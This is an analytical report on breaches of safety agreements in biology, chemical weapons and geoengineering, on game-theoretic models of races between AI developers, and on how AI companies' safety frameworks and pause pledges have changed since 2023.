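Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted his followers to help bring it about. The sect had never signed a safety agreement, but it broke criminal law and a norm against poison weapons that, among states, dated back to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Followers' donations and the sect's businesses made it rich. It recruited science graduates and bought equipment through companies it controlled.

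The sect first tried biological weapons, but its attacks failed. The anthrax it released was a harmless strain used for vaccines. It later used the nerve agent sarin, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sarin attacks injured thousands more.

Neighbours had complained of fumes from one of the sect's compounds, and the police found chemical traces in the soil nearby months before the subway attack. The police were preparing to raid the sect when it attacked Tokyo, apparently to disrupt the raids. Japan then made it a crime to possess sarin, and in 2018 it executed Asahara and twelve of his followers.

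### Russ George's iron dumping, 2012

Iron makes plankton grow, and plankton absorb carbon dioxide, so some people hope to slow climate change by fertilising the sea with iron. Whether the carbon stays there is disputed. In 2008, 191 countries agreed to a moratorium on large commercial schemes until scientists understood the effects better. *The Return of a Dangerous Ecological Criminal*, a page by the campaign group Sea Shepherd, says that George, an American businessman, dismissed this moratorium as "mythology".

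Discover's *Rogue Geoengineer Illegally Dumped Tons of Iron Into the Pacific in July* reports that he had earlier planned to fertilise waters near the Galapagos and the Canary Islands in 2007, but gave up when his company failed and Spain and Portugal closed their ports to his boats. He then found backers in Old Massett, an indigenous village in western Canada, which put in more than $1 million. The president of the Haida nation told Climate Central (2012) that the villagers had voted for a "salmon enhancement project" and would have refused if they had known it might do harm or breach an international convention.

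In July 2012 the project spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust off the Canadian coast. ETC Group, a watchdog that opposes climate engineering, exposed it that October. The group puts the amount at 120 tons or more and says the iron was at least partly responsible for a plankton bloom of 10,000 square kilometres, in an account reproduced in Weather Modification History's *The Haida Salmon Restoration Project* (2013). George replied that the amount was negligible compared with what enters the oceans naturally, and that he was helping a community make a living.

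Nobody has shown that the iron did lasting damage. Marine Link (2012) reported that the countries in the treaties on dumping at sea expressed "grave concern". The following year, they agreed an amendment to regulate ocean fertilisation. Canadian officials carried out searches, according to CBC's *B.C. village’s ocean fertilization experiment probed* (2013).

### Two restraints that held

In July 1974 a committee led by the biologist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments, because altered bacteria might spread dangerous genes. The pause lasted until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, which proposed resuming work under safeguards. Cook-Deegan knows of no violations of the pause, although the researchers were rivals and faced no legal penalties.

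At least one group broke the NIH guidelines that replaced the pause. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich of the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the director hadn't yet certified. Ullrich was new to the country and apparently didn't know the difference between approval and certification. His group destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Its leaders didn't mention the breach when they announced their success in May, and it became public only when the journal Science reported it in September. A separate accusation against a Harvard scientist, who had openly called the dangers imaginary, turned out to be a confusion over paperwork.

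Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they took the hazard seriously, and later because a breach could have damaged public trust in them and brought harsher laws. He expects there would have been more violations if the rules had been more burdensome or made less scientific sense. The original pause was easy to follow because it was short, covered only some experiments and came from the scientists themselves.

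The taboo against human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning people. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced evidence. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also made cloning claims that nobody has confirmed.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because cloning is difficult and few people want it. Scientists first reported cloning monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep in 2018. In 1997 Cook-Deegan could think of no compelling reason to clone a human, and suggested that a moratorium might mainly serve to stop "an egocentric billionaire". Embryo editing is a harder test of restraint, because the prospect of healthy children is much more tempting.

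### Embryo editing since 2018

As of July 2026, McCarthy still described He Jiankui as the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation. Reports of a third edited baby from his project, due in 2019, were unconfirmed when *Human genome editing* described the case.

The agreement itself has been less stable. The organisers of a second summit in 2018 called trials too risky for the time being, but said it was time to define a responsible path towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Leading scientists writing in *Nature* called for a moratorium. An advisory committee of the World Health Organization said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed, but did not recommend a moratorium.

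Companies have since entered the field. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering starting pregnancies with edited embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from its New York laboratory, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Implanting an edited embryo remains illegal in the United States, and Tie says she wants to collect enough safety evidence to persuade Congress to change the law.

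That is an attempt to change the agreement, which is very different from breaking it in secret. Newer editing methods are also more accurate than those of 2018, so the case for a complete ban may be weaker. But the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told NPR he feared the company would rush and make a mistake that set back the whole field. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest.

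### Who broke the agreements

| Violator | Kind of actor | Near the technical frontier? | Main fault | Known harm | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He Jiankui | Little-known scientist | No, the tool was widely available | Poor judgement | Untested genetic changes in at least two children | Prison and a fine |
| Martin Cline | Respected insider | Yes, but with an untested method | Poor judgement | Two patients irradiated without benefit | Lost his post and several grants |
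| Soviet Union | State | Yes | Bad intent, with low effort on safety | At least 66 deaths | Suspicion, but no penalty that stopped the work |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Fringe group | No | Bad intent | More than 20 deaths, thousands injured | Executions and prison |
| Russ George | Businessman | No | Poor judgement | None proven | Condemnation and searches |

These cases involve different kinds of actors. Aum is the only group here that fits the popular image of a fanatical sect, and its biological weapons failed. The state did the most sophisticated work and kept it up the longest.

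He Jiankui and George used tools that many others had but chose not to use, so being at the frontier mattered less than one might expect. If AI is similar, the people to worry about include those who obtain a capability some time after the leaders, such as users of open-weight models.

Most of the violators also hid or misdescribed what they were doing, unlike the sincere optimists of the unilateralist's curse, who don't know that they are the ones making the mistake. Cline knew what four experts thought of his plan, and George knew about the moratorium. Sharing more evidence with them would probably have changed little, but an outsider with the power to stop them might have made a difference.

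Cline and George also went elsewhere when one place refused them. A rule that applies only in some countries may therefore affect where a violation happens more than whether it happens, which is why Charo worries about clinics abroad.

### Whether punishment deterred others

Nobody is known to have repeated what He Jiankui did. His prison sentence may be part of the reason, but its effect is hard to separate from that of better rules, other scientists' disapproval and doubts about the method's safety. Cline's punishment was severe by academic standards, and Cook-Deegan considers it fitting for a man who wanted a reputation, but it didn't stop He Jiankui 38 years later in another country.

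The threat of punishment probably works best on people with a career to lose. It was unlikely to deter Asahara, who expected the end of the world. The Soviet Union was too powerful for anyone to punish, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the means to check compliance. George went ahead with ocean fertilization off Canada after two countries had barred him from their ports, so a mild penalty may only lead someone to be more discreet.

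A death in Shanghai suggests that established scientists may conceal a failure even in a country that has famously convicted a researcher. In March 2025 a young girl died a week after receiving an experimental gene therapy. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) describes her condition as not life-threatening. The trial did not involve embryos, and investigators later found that the hospital's ethics committee had approved it on insufficient evidence. The committee concluded within days of her death that the treatment had killed her. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026), the team published a paper in Nature in February 2026 without disclosing the death. Journalists revealed it that July, and the authorities dismissed two researchers in November.

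### Did one defector set the total?

In these cases, the least careful actor mostly did not set the overall risk. Cline endangered two patients, but his experiment did not affect the safety of other researchers' patients. The deaths in gene therapy occurred in approved trials, and included the girl in Shanghai and Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American who died in 1999. Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death* mentions two more deaths that came to light after the girl's. So patients' safety depended more on the ordinary standard of review among people who broadly followed the rules than on the one famous violator.

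The harm stayed local because of the technology. An edited embryo affects one family and its descendants, sarin disperses, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. But Alibekov said the Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which does spread between people. If the accident at Sverdlovsk had released smallpox, it wouldn't have mattered how carefully other countries had followed the convention. The argument that the least careful AI developer sets the overall risk depends on AI failures spreading in a similar way, and none of the five cases can show whether they would.

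The cases also can't be used to estimate how often people defect. Known violations are the ones that somebody exposed or admitted, and a better-run secret programme might never have come out, so defection looks rarer than it is. But a list of scandals also makes defection look more common than it is, because nobody reports on a fertility clinic that could have implanted an edited embryo and didn't.

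Even if no one is known to have broken a safety agreement, the risk that someone will break a similar one can be substantial. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 laboratories could have broken the recombinant DNA pause and that each had an independent 3% chance of doing so. All 100 would have complied about 5% of the time, so a perfect record would be unlikely but wouldn't rule out a 3% rate. If 20 AI developers each had the same independent chance of breaking a similar agreement, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. If outsiders discover only half of all violations, the same clean record is compatible with a 6% chance per laboratory, and the chance that at least one of the 20 developers would break theirs rises to 71%.

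## How competition lowers the safety a developer chooses

How careful a developer is depends partly on its rivals. A company that would test a new model for a year if it were alone in the field may release it after a month if another company is close behind. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice. In most of them, developers deliberately put little effort into safety because it takes time, even though they judge the danger correctly and don't want to do harm.

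### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

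A team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

The range µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 4, dropping them helps only a quarter as much as that increase in capability.

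Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. Game theorists call the resulting set of choices a Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach it gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. The result depends on what the teams know about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues work through three cases.

**No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This may sound odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose a team lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the extra wins bring an expected gain of 0.01 × se/µ. The cost is the added risk in the cases where the team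 would have won anyway, which is 0.01 × 1/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, where n is the number of teams, the team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of a catastrophe is 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra rivals raise the risk because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the consequences of winning recklessly.

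**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It then chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from adding risk, while a weak team can win only by gambling. But the weak teams never cut enough to change the order, so the strongest team always wins. As long as µ is below en − e + 1, the risk is

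1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

With e = 1 and µ = 1, this gives 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

**Public information.** Everybody knows everybody's capability, and what matters is the gap, ∆, between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − ∆. It would then get about s − ∆ from winning instead of s(1 − e) from losing. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader can go no higher than

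s = ∆/e

The leader's gap over the second team averages µ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no greater than e. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is again 67% for two teams and 83% for five. It rises with the number of teams because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader.

The table gives the risk for some other values, using the longer formulas that apply when some teams reach complete safety.

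| Enmity and capability range | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Nobody can measure e or µ for real developers, so the directions of these effects are more useful than the percentages. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a technology for which skill matters more than corner-cutting. Ignorance is always the safest case, but whether private or public information is worse depends on the other values.

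Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. This is because the best team in a larger group is less likely to be weak enough to take risks with safety. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches where taking risks gives little advantage. Keeping capabilities secret could also help when enmity between teams is high, but they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

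### When the least careful team never finishes

In the no-information case, all five teams choose the same safety level, and the risk is 80%. So a race can be very dangerous even when no developer is less careful than the others.

With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, the weakest team is the least careful and the winner is the most careful. The less careful teams lose, so they raise the risk only through their effect on the leader, which would choose complete safety if it had no rivals but takes chances to stay ahead of them.

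The strongest team is also the safest, which is reassuring only if the weaker teams never finish. Suppose there are five teams, with e = 1 and µ = 5. Each team's safety is then x/5, so the levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's safety averages five-sixths, so the risk is 17%. If the other four teams also completed their systems at the levels they had chosen, and failures were independent, all five systems would avoid failure only about 3% of the time, making the combined risk about 97%.

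The assumption that only the winner's safety matters is reasonable if the first powerful AI ends the race, as in Yudkowsky's first-mover scenario. It is much less reasonable if rivals launch similar systems a few months later.

### When the winner is uncertain and the loser counts too

In the original model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a lot of risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state that leads by L in the score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

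More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that learn they are close both cut back sharply on safety. In one simulation, with enmity of 0.9, public information was riskier than private information only when the decisiveness parameter m was above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against hype about rapid, certain progress, which can make a race look more decisive than it is.

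The paper illustrates this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and in 1944 the United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project.

The missile race is another example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. This is good evidence that a mistaken fear of a rival can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles isn't the same as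 building them carelessly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. They use a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, since a state that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. This adds the loser's risk to the winner's, and it also makes both states less careful, because a state's precautions slow only that state, while part of the benefit goes to the other state if the other wins. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, each state chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner's counts, unless it was already at or near complete safety.

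The change can also affect which state is least careful. When enmity is below its maximum and states know only their own capability, the weakest states become more careful, because their conduct matters even if they lose. The biggest risks then come from moderately strong states, which are also more likely to win than the weakest ones.

A developer chooses less safety when its rival cares less about catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less about a disaster than democracies do. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. They base the assumption on research about military casualties, so it may not hold for AI, but the mechanism would be the same for any two developers who differ in this way.

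### When a laggard gambles

Developers can also wait to use a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that have this option. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far less capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage.

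In the second situation, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, presumably because it no longer has to gamble to have a chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, the closest races are the most dangerous. The option to wait may explain the difference. Help for a laggard, such as cheaper computing, could therefore raise or lower the risk depending on how hostile the rivals are.

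*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can backfire. Suppose a state refuses to deploy its most powerful system because it carries a 20% risk, and uses an older one with a 5% risk instead. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 10%, the state may deploy it, raising the risk it takes from 5% to 10%. This can only happen when competitors have been holding back their riskiest technology. If they were already deploying it, making it safer is a clear gain.

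### When the least careful developer wins

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers with equal ability, so the winner depends on who skips safety. In the main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whoever earns the most.

When the final prize far outweighs the profits along the way, developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%. Unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, so being unsafe benefits the group only if they keep their gains more than two-thirds of the time.

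With two teams, safe behaviour takes hold only if the risk is above 78%. Two safe teams split the prize evenly, as do two unsafe teams, but an unsafe team takes the whole prize against a safe one. Across both kinds of opponent, being unsafe therefore earns three times as much as being safe, before counting speed and setbacks. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe.

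With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who wins the race in this model. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with private information, the least careful developer instead finishes last. Which model is more realistic depends on whether skipping safety precautions can make up for a lack of talent and computing power.

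Safe behaviour also does much better when the final prize is a long way off and developers earn mainly from current products. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some such cases. But their measure of social welfare counts only what the developers earn, so it leaves out a catastrophe's effects on the rest of the world. If it included them, safety would be the better collective choice at much lower levels of risk.

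In Han and colleagues' model, every developer competes with every other on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated races in which a few developers had many more connections than the rest, and found much less unsafe development. Giving each developer the same small number of connections made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that interventions aimed at a minority could influence everyone. That minority would be the best-connected developers, who aren't necessarily the least careful.

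### An experiment with rival players

These models assume that developers calculate their interests or copy successful developers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

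In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, a player earned 2.4 units for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an unsafe rival, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

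A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Players could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of people's attitudes to risk to predict who would play Unsafe, but it didn't.

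The rules of the game may help explain the first failure. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race, that round adds a setback risk of 10% if the maximum is 90%, and 6.7% if the maximum is 60%. Players who wanted to play unsafe only rarely therefore had nearly the same incentive to do so in both groups.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just played Safe themselves and were level in the race, the coefficient in the fullest statistical model was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. Such a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after a rival's unsafe choice.

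The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices and players who were behind made more. But this pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slight increase in unsafe choices.

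Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the planned tests had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them with new data. They also warn that the patterns don't establish cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if they could also harm bystanders, or less careful if somebody else would bear the loss.

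It makes sense that people respond to what a rival has just done. If companies do the same, one developer's carelessness could spread to others that weren't inclined to take risks, and a visible return to caution might spread too.

### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argue that the outcome isn't fixed. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They list five factors that make developers likelier to cooperate, meaning that each invests enough in safety on the understanding that the others will too:

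- high trust that others will cooperate;
- a large shared gain if everyone does;
- a small loss for a developer that cooperates when others don't;
- a small gain for a developer that cheats when others cooperate;
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

An invented example with two developers shows how these factors work. Each developer scores 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it scores 4 and the careful one scores 0. Each developer therefore does better by being careless whatever the other does, so trusting its rival to be careful gives it no reason to be careful itself. The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful before it does better by being careful too.

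| Payoffs | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| As above | No amount is enough |
| The only careless developer gets 2 instead of 4 | More than 50% |
| The same, and each gets 4 instead of 3 if both are careful | More than 33% |
| Only the first change, and a careful developer with a careless rival gets 0.5 instead of 0 | More than 33% |
| Only the first change, and each gets 0.5 instead of 1 if both are careless | More than 33% |

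Once a developer no longer gains by cheating against a careful rival, the race resembles the weakest-link game that Brooks describes, in which contributing is worthwhile if you expect the other player to contribute. Developers can then help each other by proving that they are careful. Askell and colleagues suggest joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting standards, and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Companies can agree on safety and still compete to build the best product.

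Other industries show that a race to the bottom isn't inevitable. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. In the example, these pressures reduce what a developer gains by being the only careless one.

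The advantage of being first may also be smaller than the race models assume. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may have no finish line, in which case a company that loses one round can compete in the next. But companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially if none were far ahead.

Askell and colleagues concede that the pressures that keep other industries safe are weaker for AI. A developer bears only part of the harm it risks, and customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. If one breakthrough put a developer many years ahead, customers and courts might have no time to react. These pressures are therefore weakest for the disasters that most concern this report.

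Cooperation is also harder with more than two developers. Suppose there are five, and one careless developer does as much damage to the others' interests as four would. If being careful is the better choice only when there is at least a 33% chance that all four rivals are careful too, a developer must be about 76% confident that each rival will be careful, assuming their choices are independent. If it is certain of three but thinks the fourth has only a 30% chance of being careful, it does better by being careless. One distrusted rival can therefore lead developers who would otherwise have cooperated to be careless, even if that rival never builds a dangerous system.

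## What developers have done under competition

Race models and experiments use invented payoffs, but real developers have left a public record since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. Developers have both weakened and strengthened their safety practices since then, and sometimes the same company has done both in the same year.

### What each kind of race predicts

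In the simplest version of a race to the bottom, a developer that cares little about safety cuts back on it first, and more careful developers follow to avoid falling behind. A careful developer might also cut back first if it expects a rival to. In both cases, the careful developer would likely give its rivals as the reason.

In a race to the top, a developer puts more effort into safety because its rivals have done so, or because customers, staff or the law reward it. We would expect a careful developer to move first and others to then adopt similar measures.

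In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it had hoped its original framework would lead other developers to publish similar ones, which might then become industry standards or influence laws. It also wanted the framework to make its own staff finish safeguards before they trained or launched more dangerous models.

If a developer changes course because of its own accident, regardless of what its rivals are doing, neither kind of race explains the change. So the timing of each change and the reason given for it matter as much as its direction.

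### How the pause pledges weakened

A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards are inadequate. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures.

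A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards or decline to pause, depending on what rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's clause through successive versions of its policy. OpenAI's equivalent policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the competitor clause in it. OpenAI calls two levels of dangerous capability High and Critical.

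| Framework | When the developer promises to hold back | What rivals' conduct changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | When it can't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level | It may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor's reckless project that threatens imminent global catastrophe |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | The same | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
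| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't rise |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | For highly capable models, when it has a clear lead or when all rivals at or near that level have strong safeguards | It starts from lower requirements and raises them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead |

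Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

Anthropic's reason for weakening its pledge in 2026 is close to the argument that the least careful developer sets the overall risk. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. The company concedes that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic was therefore responding partly to what rivals might do, which fits a race to the bottom even if no rival had just cut its own safeguards.

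The new conditions for a delay are hard to meet. One requires all relevant rivals to have strong safeguards, so a single careless company near the frontier can prevent it from being met. If there were five relevant rivals, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards at each, it would find such evidence at all five only 33% of the time. The other condition requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. That will also be rare if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

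When neither condition holds, the competitor commitments don't require Anthropic to pause, but it still can, as it clarified in an April revision (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same reasoning.

Developers have also loosened their frameworks for reasons other than competition. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left too little time to develop better tests. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, arguing that the dangers in question depended little on employees stealing a model. Such changes may be reasonable, but they make a framework easier to comply with.

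People disagree about how much was lost when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They had already doubted that the company would pause. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but came to prefer an honest, weaker policy to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think the pledge had made it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and that dropping it makes such a deployment more likely.

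Critics were more worried about the example Anthropic set. One commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* insists that Anthropic clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise is less strict than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a developer can argue that releasing a similar one adds little risk. The least careful rival would then set the standard by which OpenAI judges its own release.

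The 2025 framework had a mixed reception in other respects. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but not much of a commitment, because the framework generally didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

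The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. A reviewer noted that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pledge in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid. The Institute says some of the four cited conditions about competitors. It explicitly identifies such conditions at Anthropic and OpenAI but is much less clear about Google DeepMind's and Meta's reasons.

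Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Anthropic's own text confirms the finding about Anthropic. "Weakened" is more debatable for OpenAI, which still promised not to release a High-level model without sufficient safeguards.

Anthropic, which has the highest safety grade, had a competitor clause from the start, broadened it six months before OpenAI revised its framework, and later dropped its pause pledge. Four of the five companies with the lowest grades had no framework, and so no published pause pledge to weaken. The order of events doesn't fit the idea that a careless developer cuts safeguards first and the others follow. The leading developers seem to have responded more to what rivals might do than to any particular cut a rival had made. It is unclear whether they copied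 each other or reached the same conclusion separately.

Military work is a better example of careful companies moving towards the policies of less careful ones. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. But government money may explain this equally well as competition, and selling to an army isn't in itself careless.

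### Where rivals followed each other upwards

The spread of safety frameworks is the strongest evidence for a race to the top, in which rivals follow a careful company's lead. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later built filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

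But it is much easier for a company to publish a safety framework than to follow it when doing so harms its business. Now that some laws require frameworks, a new one is also weaker evidence that a company is following a rival's example. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Outside testing has also spread, though it isn't always very independent. Meta ran more internal and external tests than before, and the Institute's reviewers praised OpenAI's broad use of outside testers. The reviewers also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish.

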